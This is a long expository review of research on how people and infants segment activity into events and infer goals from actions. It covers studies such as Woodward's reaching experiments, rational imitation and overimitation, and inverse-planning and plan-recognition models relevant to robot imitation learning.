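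Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*, built a computer model to find out which signal divides activity more like people do. They used films of five actors doing everyday things such as making breakfast. Three times a second, the model received a list of 30 numbers summarising the actor's posture and movement and the objects in the scene, and it had to predict the next list. The researchers supplied the names and positions of the objects, so the model didn't need to recognise a cup from an image.

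The model contains a library of small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. Each network learns how one kind of event unfolds, and only one is active at a time. If $x_t$ is the list that actually arrives and $\hat{x}_t$ is the active network's prediction, the error is the distance between them,

$$e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert.$$

The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance among 32 predictions for the same moment, each made with a different random selection of the network's connections switched off. The more closely the predictions agree, the better the network has probably learned this kind of moment.

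One version of the model searches its library of networks when error is high, and the other does so when uncertainty is high. The model can then keep the active network, reset it, switch to another or create a new one. A change of network counts as a boundary between steps.

Nguyen and colleagues trained both versions on a single pass through 18 hours of video, then tested them on another 3 hours and 39 minutes against boundaries marked by human viewers. Neither version received feedback about where those boundaries were, but the researchers had adjusted the settings so that the number of boundaries roughly matched the human count at the fine grain. On a scale where 0 is the agreement of randomly shuffled boundaries and 1 is the typical agreement of a human viewer with the group, the uncertainty version scored 0.46 and the error version 0.32. The uncertainty version still did better when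 both used the same settings. It also did about as well as a version that searched the library at every moment, which scored 0.44.

A system that only predicts the next third of a second, with no representation of goals, gets almost halfway to the human level of agreement. The uncertainty version sometimes changed networks several times in quick succession, and 15% of its neighbouring boundaries were less than a second apart. Nobody knows whether human brains do this too.

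Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, looked for both signals in people. They scanned 45 people as they watched four videos, and compared the scans with boundaries from the two models and from 30 other viewers who had pressed buttons online. Each model helped predict where the online viewers pressed, even after the researchers controlled for the other, and uncertainty was the stronger predictor. Together the models explained about 20% of the variance in the human boundaries. The researchers estimate that no predictor could explain more than $0.6^2$, or 36%, because viewers' own markings have a reliability of only about 0.6.

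In the scans, patterns of brain activity shifted around both kinds of boundary, in regions that only partly overlapped. Error-driven boundaries were associated with shifts in the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex, and uncertainty-driven boundaries with shifts in parietal areas involved in attention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that two mechanisms update a person's model of events. The scans give some support for this, but some of the shifts came about 12 seconds before the error-driven boundaries, so a spike in error can't have caused them.

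### When nothing surprising happens

Some boundaries involve no surprise. If a cook announces that the soup is done and dessert is next, viewers will presumably still remember two events. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) argue in *Prediction error is out of context* that shifts between stable contexts structure memory more than prediction error does.

In one study, people judged series of photographs by a rule, such as whether the object was bigger than a shoebox, and were later asked which of two pictures had come first. People usually remember the order better when both pictures belong to the same event, so a drop in accuracy indicates a boundary between them. In the first experiment, every sixth picture broke the pattern, which then resumed. Accuracy fell only from 68% within events to 64% across the interruption. In the second, the new rule lasted for six pictures, and accuracy fell from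 70% to 58%.

To remove the surprise, the last experiment showed people a counter of how many pictures remained before the category and rule would change. Accuracy dropped from 68% to 56% with the counter and from 67% to 56% without it, so knowing in advance made almost no difference.

Surprise had some effect in the third experiment, where isolated interruptions reduced accuracy from 64% to 57%. The counter also didn't reveal which picture would come next, so much could still surprise participants. Sorting photographs is also very different from watching someone cook. Güler and colleagues measured how people remember a sequence, while button presses record how they divide it as it happens, and the two may follow different rules. But the results are evidence against the idea that a boundary in memory requires a failed prediction. They also suggest distinguishing surprises from step boundaries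 in demonstrations. If a cook silences a ringing phone and goes back to stirring, the ring is a surprise, but it probably shouldn't split the stirring into two steps.

### Do boundaries follow goals or movements?

An activity can become more or less predictable while its goal stays the same. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* (2018) gives the example of a hotdog over a fire. It warms up predictably for several minutes, and then it's hard to tell when browning will turn to burning, though the cook's goal hasn't changed.

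People may also use changes in movement to divide activity into steps. In everyday activities such as folding laundry, people's movements tend to change when their goals do, and Levine and colleagues report that movement information alone often gives much the same boundaries as all the information in the scene. Su and Swallow cite an experiment in which viewers marked similar boundaries whether a film ran forwards or backwards. An explanation based on goals has difficulty accounting for this result, because it's hard to see what someone is trying to achieve in a reversed action, such as milk flowing from a glass back into its container.

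Levine and colleagues describe programs that find the boundaries between steps from movement features alone. The programs' boundaries agreed closely with people's for strings of arbitrary actions, but less closely for complex, purposeful activities such as assembling a saxophone or making a bed. Agreement was also lower for large steps than for small ones. People's knowledge affects where they place boundaries too. When people watched figure skating, experts' boundaries followed the goals of the routine more closely than novices' did, although both groups saw the same movements.

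Su and Swallow tested how event boundaries relate to changes in an actor's actions and goals. They had 135 students watch someone tidy an office and someone do laundry, each filmed both from the actor's forehead and from a tripod. Half the students pressed a key whenever the actor's action changed and half whenever the goal changed, and everyone also marked events in the usual way. They marked about 18 action changes, 4 goal changes and between 5 and 6 events per minute. In all the tasks, students agreed on the timing more than would be expected by chance. Event boundaries were associated with both action changes and goal changes, even after Su and Swallow controlled for how much the image changed and when the actor touched or released an object.

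This is good evidence that viewers don't simply respond to flicker on the screen, but weaker evidence that they divide activity by goals. Total change in the image and contact with objects don't capture posture, the speed of the hands and much else, so movement could still account for some of the association. The tasks were also rather alike, because Su and Swallow told viewers to look for goals that cover a sequence of behaviour, which is close to what many people would call an event.

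For a learner, how coarse the boundaries are may matter more than their exact timing. In the kitchen scene with the cracker box, a viewer would probably mark a fine boundary once the box is in storage, whether the person was tidying or clearing a path. The coarse boundaries should depend on which goal the viewer infers. A viewer who thinks the person was tidying sees two jobs and should mark a boundary between them, while one who thinks the box was in the way sees a single job, getting the bowl onto the stove.

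## How infants and children separate a goal from the means

An infant can notice a badly placed pause without knowing what the actor wants. To test whether infants connect an action with a goal, researchers need to change either the goal or the movement while keeping the other the same.

### Reaching for the same toy

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward separated the goal of a reach from its path by swapping two toys. Infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of the toys until they grew bored and looked away sooner. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. In some trials the actor reached along a new path to the same toy, and in others she reached along the old path to the other toy. The infants presumably looked longer at the change that mattered more to them.

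Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped a different toy, even though her arm moved just as before. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker pattern. The nine-month-olds showed no such preference when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, so they weren't simply linking the toy with whatever had touched it.

Infants also attribute goals to things that aren't people. *Goal representation in the infant brain* (Southgate, Begus and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which they did so with mechanical claws and animated shapes. The researchers worried that the field depends too heavily on looking times, so they measured brain activity instead. Eighteen nine-month-olds watched a cartoon cone go around a barrier to collect one of two shapes. Part of the left parietal cortex responded more when the cone went for a new shape than when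 it repeated its choice. The researchers varied the cone's path separately, so a new path can't explain the difference. Adults show a similar response in a similar brain region. The sample was small, and the researchers had to exclude another 22 infants, mostly for fussiness.

### Completing an action that failed

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested four groups of ten 18-month-olds. The first group watched an adult try and fail at five tasks, three times each, without looking or sounding disappointed. For example, his hand slipped off the end of a toy dumbbell as he tried to pull it apart, and he dropped a string of beads outside the cylinder he was trying to lower it into. The second group saw him succeed, the third saw him handle the objects without attempting the tasks, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

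The children who saw only failures completed the intended action in 40 of 50 trials, about as often as those who saw it succeed (38 of 50). Those who saw the experimenter merely handle the objects completed it in 10 of 50 trials, and those who saw nothing completed it in 12. The children who saw failures probably weren't using trial and error, because they took only about five seconds to complete an action, compared with four for those who saw successes. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on the same failures would learn to copy the failed movements, such as letting go of the dumbbell.

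The handling group makes it less likely that the failed attempts just drew attention to the important parts of each object. In that group, the adult also ran a stick over the button that other children saw him try to press, and slid a loop past the prong it was supposed to hang on.

In a further experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device pull at the dumbbell and slip off without separating it. Of those who saw the person, 60% then pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the device. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals. The experiment does not establish this, because no group saw the device succeed. The children may have recognised the device's apparent goal but not wanted to copy a machine.

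### Accidents, and movements that are the point

A successful demonstration can also include things the demonstrator didn't mean to do. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello tested whether 20 infants would copy such accidents in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (1998). An adult performed two-step actions on objects that made something interesting happen. She said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant them, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidents. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as the accidental ones. Both kinds contributed to the interesting results, so an attempt to reproduce those results can't alone explain the difference. But the infants might have learned that people don't repeat actions that go with "Woops!", without thinking about what the adult intended.

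Sometimes the movement itself is what the demonstrator wants to show. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello describe an experiment in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house without the hopping. If there was no house, they copied the hopping, apparently because they took it to be the goal rather than a means of reaching one.

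Similarly, nine of the ten children who had only watched Meltzoff handle the objects copied at least one of his arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Young children seem to look for a result first and copy the movement if they can't find one, so a learner that always discards the movement and keeps the result would differ from them.

### The cheapest way to a goal

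The *principle of efficient action* is a more general rule for telling goals from means. An observer who follows it expects people to reach their goals by the most efficient means the situation allows. If someone uses a less efficient means, the observer looks for a reason, such as an obstacle or a further goal. For example, a person who lifts a bowl high over a jar is avoiding the jar, but the same lift with nothing in the way needs another explanation. Some goal-inference programs use a mathematical version of this rule.

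From early on, infants appear to expect an agent to reach for an object directly when nothing is in the way. Southgate and colleagues describe experiments in which infants repeatedly saw an agent reach over an obstacle to get to an object. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants from about six months looked longer if the agent kept making the detour, even though they had seen that movement all along.

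In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király applied the principle to imitation. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, she had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands were free. For others, she pretended to be cold and used her hands to hold the blanket closed. More infants copied the forehead touch when her hands had been free.

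According to the efficiency explanation, the infant first works out that the adult's goal is to light the lamp and that using a hand is normally the most efficient way to do it. If the adult's hands are busy, her forehead is the most efficient means she has left. The infant's own hands are free, so the infant has no reason to copy her. If the adult's hands are free but she uses her forehead anyway, she presumably has a reason, and the infant copies her in case the reason matters. Psychologists call this *rational imitation*.

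### A distracting blanket

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, noticed that the two scenes differed in more than whether the adult's hands were free. An adult wrapped up to the neck in a blanket is a strange sight, and infants staring at the blanket may pay less attention to what she does with her head. The researchers repeated the original experiment and added two conditions in which the efficiency and distraction explanations lead to different predictions.

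In one new condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant without using her hands, for instance by kicking a ball. By the time she touched the lamp, the infant had got used to the blanket. In the other new condition, her hands were free, but she put two black boxes with red smiley faces on the table. Altogether, 58 infants took part.

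| What the infant saw | Used the head | Efficiency predicts | Distraction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free, loose blanket | 10 of 14 | Often | Often |
| Wrapped in blanket just before the demonstration | 4 of 14 | Rarely | Rarely |
| Wrapped in blanket since the warm-up | 11 of 15 | Rarely | Often |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 | Often | Less often |

The top two rows replicate the 2002 result. In the third row, the adult's hands were as busy as in the second, but 73% of infants used their heads, compared with 29% in the second row. That difference is statistically significant and is a problem for the efficiency account, because five minutes of play without hands should have made her constraint more obvious.

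The smiley faces provide much weaker evidence. In that condition, 53% used their heads, which doesn't differ significantly from the 71% with the loose blanket or the 29% with the newly wrapped one. Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend across the three conditions, but the two original conditions already differed significantly, so the trend adds little. They describe the results in the new conditions as the exact opposite of what rational imitation predicts. The direction is reversed, but the gap between 11 of 15 and 8 of 15 could easily be chance (p is about 0.26 on the same kind of test they used elsewhere).

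Someone defending the efficiency account could also question the warm-up. The adult could have let go of the blanket at any time. After watching her kick a ball and manage without her hands for five minutes, an infant may have decided that the game was to avoid using hands. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, though it was made after the fact.

Markus Paulus and colleagues had proposed another explanation in 2011. An infant who touches a lamp with its forehead always puts both hands on the table for balance. In the original experiment, only the adult with free hands had put hers on the table, so infants may have copied her more because they could adopt the same posture. Beisert and colleagues report that infants seldom copied the forehead touch when the adult held her empty hands in the air, and often copied it when she held a soft ball in each hand. This is roughly the reverse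 of what efficiency predicts. But matching posture can't explain why infants copied an adult who had been wrapped in a blanket since the warm-up, because her hands weren't on the table.

Beisert and colleagues argue that distraction explains all these findings, since hands in the air also look odd. But almost anything that reduces copying can be called distracting afterwards. A better test would measure where infants look during the demonstration and check whether those who miss the forehead touch are the ones who don't copy it.

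An experiment without a blanket also supports rational imitation. Twelve-month-olds copied an adult's particular action more often when she had chosen it freely than when a barrier had forced her to use it. Beisert and colleagues suspect that perceptual explanations may also account for similar findings in 12-month-olds, chimpanzees and dogs. Researchers therefore still dispute whether infants reason about efficiency when they decide what to copy. The experiments in which infants look longer at needless detours don't depend on the lamp, so infants may well expect efficient action without using that expectation to choose what to imitate.

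### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that plainly contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call *overimitation*. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reports that it appears between 18 months and three years and increases through childhood into adulthood. Great apes overimitate much less. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reports that in tasks with objects, they are more likely to reach the demonstrated goal in their own way than to copy the method.

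Children who overimitate may still separate the goal from the means, even though copying useless steps suggests otherwise. Under the principle of efficient action, an observer looks for a reason when somebody does more than necessary, and a useless step is an extreme case of that. The three main accounts of overimitation differ over what reason the child finds.

On the causal account, the child assumes that an adult wouldn't deliberately perform a step unless it did something, even if the mechanism is hidden. This assumption is often sensible. For example, a child who watches someone rinse rice before cooking it can't see what the rinsing achieves.

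On the normative account, children copy an unnecessary step because they think it is part of the proper way to do the task. Rizvanović and colleagues explain this with a hierarchy of goals. A child who thinks the result matters most can use any method, but if the child thinks the method matters most, the unnecessary step becomes part of the goal. They cite experiments in which three- to six-year-olds copied more unnecessary actions when adults presented the actions as a convention rather than as a way of getting something.

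On the social account, children copy to be like the demonstrator or to get on with them. In an experiment that Rizvanović and colleagues describe, four- and five-year-olds saw an efficient and an inefficient way to open a puzzle box. They were more likely to use the inefficient way when the person who had demonstrated it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient way when they were alone. This is hard to explain if they thought the extra steps were necessary. However, they had just seen the box open without those steps, so the experiment is a weak test of the causal account for children who have seen only one method.

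Rizvanović and colleagues tested 101 children aged three to six. Each child watched either one adult or two adults acting together get a hidden object out of a box by opening doors and unhooking a string. The demonstration also included tapping the top of the box with a T-shaped stick, which did nothing. The researchers expected more copying after the joint demonstration, because acting together might make the tap look like a convention. But 49% of children copied the tap after a joint demonstration and 58% after an individual one, which isn't a significant difference. Whether the tap needed two coordinated hands also made no difference.

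This null result is only weak evidence against the normative account. The two adults avoided looking at each other during the demonstration, and only one of them took the object out at the end, so children may not have seen a joint activity. The finding that only about half the children copied the tap in any condition is more useful, because it shows that overimitation isn't automatic, though it is common at this age.

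The three accounts can all be true of different children or different occasions, and they imply different behaviour for a robot. If children copy the useless step because they wrongly believe it helps cause the result, a robot that can tell it's unnecessary should leave it out. But if the step is a custom, leaving it out means failing at part of the task.

### Does practice help?

Some researchers think infants learn to read other people's goals by pursuing goals of their own. Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Shifting goals* with 48 eight-month-olds and a toy placed out of reach on a cloth. The infants had 13 chances to pull the cloth and get the toy, with demonstrations along the way. They then watched a woman repeatedly pull one of two cloths and take the toy on it, until they lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys, and the woman grasped either the same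 cloth, now holding a different toy, or the other cloth, now holding the toy she had taken before.

Infants who had learned to pull the cloth while watching the toy looked about 2.4 seconds longer when the woman went for a different toy, so they seemed to think the toy had been her goal. Infants who had learned less well looked about 2.7 seconds longer when she used a different cloth, as if she had been after the cloth. Another group, who only watched an experimenter pull cloths, showed no preference, although they saw an average of 24 good pulls, nearly four times as many as the first group had produced.

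This pattern is weaker evidence for a benefit of practice than it looks. The trained infants as a whole showed no preference for either change. The effect appears only when the researchers divide them by how well they learned, which wasn't randomly assigned. The successful infants might have been readier to understand the woman's action even without training, although they didn't differ from the others in age, attention or skill before training. Their preference for the change of toy was only marginally stronger than that of infants who had watched or had no training (p = 0.095).

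Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, used a design that avoids this problem. They randomly assigned 80 nine-month-olds to practise pulling toys in with a cane either before or after a test. In the test, an experimenter placed the crook of a cane around one of two toys without moving it, then let the infant choose a toy. Infants who had already practised chose the experimenter's toy 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. Chance was 50%.

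This is good evidence that the training changed the infants' choices. It's less clear that they learned about goals by succeeding at the task. Unlike in the result with the cloths, how well an infant learned to use the cane didn't predict its choices, and the infants who gained most had started with weaker problem-solving skills, according to their parents. Chung and colleagues point out that they handed over the toy after every practice trial, including the failed ones. An infant could have learned only that it would be given the toy in the crook.

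Any practice also lets infants see the action more often and learn what it does, so it's hard to isolate the contribution of movement. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12-Month-Old Infants’ Processing of Other People’s Manual Actions*, tried to do so by interfering with movement. They gently taped the fingers of 48 infants so that they couldn't form a grip, and had them watch an adult reach towards a large and a small object with her hand shaped to grip one of them. Taping had no overall effect on where the infants looked. However, it reduced looking at the matching object more in infants with better fine motor skills (p = 0.017), which fits the idea that skilled infants use their own motor system to interpret a grip. But even with their hands free, infants as a group didn't prefer the matching object, so the tape had little successful prediction to disrupt.

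Practice can't be the only way infants come to understand goals, since they attribute goals to cartoon shapes whose movements they could never make. Whether they need practice to understand reaching is also contested. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up unaided, usually fail Woodward's two-toy test, but Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that infants can infer the goal of a reach without any experience of reaching themselves.

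Knowing an action's goal may also contribute less to imitation than one would expect. In *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 104 twelve-month-olds while an experimenter took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on. On average, the infants looked at the top of the pig's head 288 milliseconds before the hat got there. The 18 infants who later put the hat back themselves had looked 493 milliseconds ahead, compared with 245 for the rest. After the researchers controlled for general cognitive development, how early an infant looked no longer significantly predicted whether it would imitate. With only 18 imitators, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the 86 infants who did not put the hat back had also, on average, anticipated where it was going.

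## Inferring a goal by assuming the agent plans well

An observer can infer a person's goal by assuming that the person acts efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer works out what an efficient person would do and compares it with what this person did. Researchers call this *inverse planning* because ordinary planning starts with a goal and produces actions. It needs no earlier examples of people pursuing the same goal, but the observer has to know what each action does and roughly how much time or effort it takes.

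### Bayes' rule for goals

Let $g$ be a possible goal, and let $s_i$ and $a_i$ be the state and the agent's action at step $i$. After $t$ steps, the probability of the goal is

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g')}.$$

$P(g)$ is the *prior*, the probability of goal $g$ before the observer sees any actions. $P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would choose action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and the product of these over all the steps is the *likelihood*. The denominator sums over every goal $g'$ the observer is considering, so that the probabilities add up to one.

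The observer also needs a rule for how agents choose. If agents always took the best action, one clumsy step would rule out the true goal for good. Most researchers therefore assume *noisy rationality*, where better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}.$$

$C_g(s,a)$ is the total cost of reaching $g$ from state $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows the lowest-cost route. The sum runs over all actions $a'$ the agent could have taken. $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks low-cost actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always chooses the best one.

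Suppose goal A lies 4 squares east of the agent and goal B lies 4 squares north. For its first few steps the agent can only go east or north, and each move costs 1. A step off course costs 2 more in total, because the agent has to make up for it later. Reaching A therefore costs 4 if the agent starts east and 6 if it starts north, so

$$P(\text{east} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-4\beta}}{e^{-4\beta}+e^{-6\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}.$$

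With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a step east is 0.88 under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. Each step east multiplies the odds for A by $e^{2\beta}$, or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the probability of A is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88, because a less reliable agent is more likely to go east by mistake.

The prior can slow this down. If B starts out nine times as likely as A, one step east (with $\beta = 1$) raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.86.

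A step is evidence about the agent's goal only if the agent could have done something else. If walls block every direction except east, the agent goes east whatever its goal is, and the observer learns nothing about the goal. The alternatives are easy to list on a grid, but *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats listing them as a central difficulty outside the laboratory, where the observer has to think up what the person might have done instead.

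### Watching circles in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this calculation with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a small circle, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Possible goals were marked A, B and C, and a wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the alien's way. Each film paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 stimuli differed in the position of C, the wall, the alien's path and the moment of the pause.

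The researchers tried three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal, so the observer can explain a detour only as noise. In the second, the agent may change its goal after any step with probability $\gamma$, which the researchers fitted to the data. In the third, the agent may head for a subgoal first. They also tested a simple heuristic, in which the observer uses only the agent's last movement and infers that the agent is going wherever it just moved towards.

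Trials with a gap in the wall distinguished the models best. If the alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the gap would have been the quicker way to B. They still did so when the most recent steps fitted both goals equally well. By then, the shortcut no longer counted the skipped gap as evidence, so it rated A and B about the same. If the alien next turned clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. The model with a fixed goal didn't, because the earlier evidence for A still outweighed one new step.

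In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien, then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements.

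| What participants judged | One fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, partway through the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

These correlations are very high, but some mean less than they seem to. In the first row, the shortcut does almost as well as the best model because all the models make similar predictions on most trials. In the second row, the models with a fixed goal or a subgoal were bound to do badly because they could produce only one answer for the whole path, while the question was about a particular moment.

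The third experiment is more informative for imitation learning. Participants expected the alien to take an indirect route if it had previously made unexplained detours through the same square, especially if those detours were long or started from different places. The effect disappeared when a wall explained the detours. A single detour could be due to inattention, so repeated detours from different starting points are stronger evidence that the agent wants something at that location.

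No single model matched the participants best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in an experiment. They calculated which model made each set of films most probable, and that model was always the one that best matched the participants. This fits their suggestion, but it isn't a very demanding test, because the first two experiments used the same set of paths and the researchers designed some of the paths in the third to suggest a subgoal.

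The participants also had a lot of help, since they knew the alien was intelligent and, in the first two experiments, could see a complete list of goals. The results don't show how people reach their judgements. People may apply a theory of how agents behave, or they may imagine being in the maze and use their own planning. Baker and colleagues point out that their models are compatible with either.

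### Handing the problem to a planner

The maze models need the cost of reaching each goal from every square. That's easy to compute for 153 squares, but a kitchen with twenty objects that can each be in ten places has $10^{20}$ arrangements. The models also need a complete record of the agent's actions. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner avoided both requirements by using an ordinary planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a stated goal.

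Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, began with a strict rule: a goal remains possible only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order, with any number of unseen actions in between. In one example, someone rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees them take the T off the A, take the R off the E, and later pick the T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions, but only "tray" can be spelled in 14 that include the three observed. Picking up the T is unnecessary for "year", which has no T, and for "yeast", which has it at the bottom.

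One wasted step can rule out every goal under this rule, including the right one. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal $g$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observed actions $O$ and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If these cost $c(g,O)$ and $c(g,\bar{O})$, then

$$P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(g,O) - c(g,\bar{O}).$$

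The observer uses this likelihood in Bayes' rule. If fitting the observations raises a plan's cost, $\Delta$ is positive and the goal becomes less probable. If every plan for the goal has to include the observed actions, the second plan doesn't exist, so its cost is treated as infinite and the likelihood is 1.

Comparing against a plan that doesn't fit the observations matters when several goals are compatible with what the agent did. Suppose an agent on a grid without diagonal moves takes one step up, and three goals lie above it: one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. The step is on a shortest path to all three, so the strict rule doesn't distinguish between them. But avoiding that step would add two steps to the path to the middle goal, while an agent heading for either of the other goals could go sideways first without taking a longer path. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods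 are 0.88 for the middle goal and 0.5 for each of the others. From equal priors, the middle goal then has a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

The same calculation applies to the cracker box in Huang and colleagues' kitchen. Under the tidying reading, every plan puts the box in storage, so the likelihood of seeing it go there is 1. Under the clearing reading, the person could have put it anywhere out of the way. Suppose the storage area is far enough away that using it adds 4 to the plan's cost, compared with using the nearest free spot. The likelihood is then $1/(1+e^4)$, or 0.02, and starting from even odds, the tidying reading has a probability of 0.98. If the storage area is as close as that spot, the likelihood is 0.5 and the tidying reading has a probability of only 0.67. A robot should therefore be much surer that the person was tidying if they went out of their way to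 put the box in storage.

This method considers only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and one of them fits the observations, that plan should have a probability of about one quarter, but the formula gives one half. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) offers a more general likelihood, which measures how far the observations diverge from a distribution based on estimated paths to the goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a model of this kind in place of an observer, so that an agent can choose a plan whose goal is easy to recognise.

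### Making sense of a failed plan

Meltzoff's toddlers could complete an action that they had only seen fail. The planner method can't infer the intended goal when a failure is permanent. If an agent breaks the only key to a door, no plan for getting through the door includes that action, so the inferred probability that the agent wanted to get through drops to zero. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by assuming that agents plan only part of the way to their goal.

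Their model agent looks ahead through a limited number of states, and the limit varies at random. The search is also noisy, though it favours states with a low cost so far and a low estimated cost to the goal. The agent then follows its partial plan exactly towards a promising state, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Its mistakes therefore come from planning too little or badly, whereas a noisily rational agent knows the best action and sometimes fails to take it.

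The observer runs this model as a program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The program keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As each new observation arrives, the program:

1. extends only those plans that have run out;
2. gives more weight to guesses that predicted the observation;
3. replaces guesses that have little weight left with copies of better ones, if too few good guesses remain.

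It can also restore a discarded goal that becomes likely again, and it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

In one of the test mazes, three coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can't get any further, but the program correctly infers that the agent was trying to reach the blue gem. The program had already ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it.

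Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with eight people on ten such journeys, six of which were inefficient or failed. Its probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard program that assumed noisy rationality. For example, when an agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem, the standard program kept giving the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats undoing earlier moves as a fairly likely slip. However, eight people is a very small sample, and the researchers had designed the journeys to bring out this difference.

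Which program is more accurate depends on the size of the problem. In the gem maze, three quarters of the way through each journey, the new program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The standard program scored 33%, the same as chance, but only because it hadn't finished calculating after nearly an hour. When the researchers told it in advance which states the agent would visit, it reached 80%. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the standard program could finish without help and was right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the new program. The main advantages of modelling limited planners are therefore that the calculation is feasible in large problems and that failures can be interpreted.

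Five people also solved the puzzles themselves, and the program identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a block-stacking task. This is encouraging for learning from demonstrations because nobody had fitted the model to those people. But an observer who allows for bad planning must also estimate how the agent plans, and behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent has a strange goal or is pursuing an ordinary one in a strange way.

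### Goals that nobody listed

All these programs choose from a list of goals. A person who sees somebody fill a kettle thinks of tea without running through everything people do in kitchens. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this with another game of lettered blocks. One hundred people watched an agent stack blocks and typed guesses at the word it was spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 such words.

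The researchers' program first proposes a few words that would complete the letters already on the table. It then uses inverse planning to check whether someone spelling each word would have made the moves so far. If the agent puts an I on top of N and K, the program may propose "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" still completes "ink", but someone spelling "pink" wouldn't cover the P they need.

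Each new guess $g$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g, \text{plans}, \text{states}, \text{actions})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

The numerator combines the prior probability of the word with how well plans for it explain everything the agent has done. $Q$ is the probability that the program would propose this word given the latest state and action. Dividing by $Q$ keeps a word from getting extra weight just because the program is likely to propose it.

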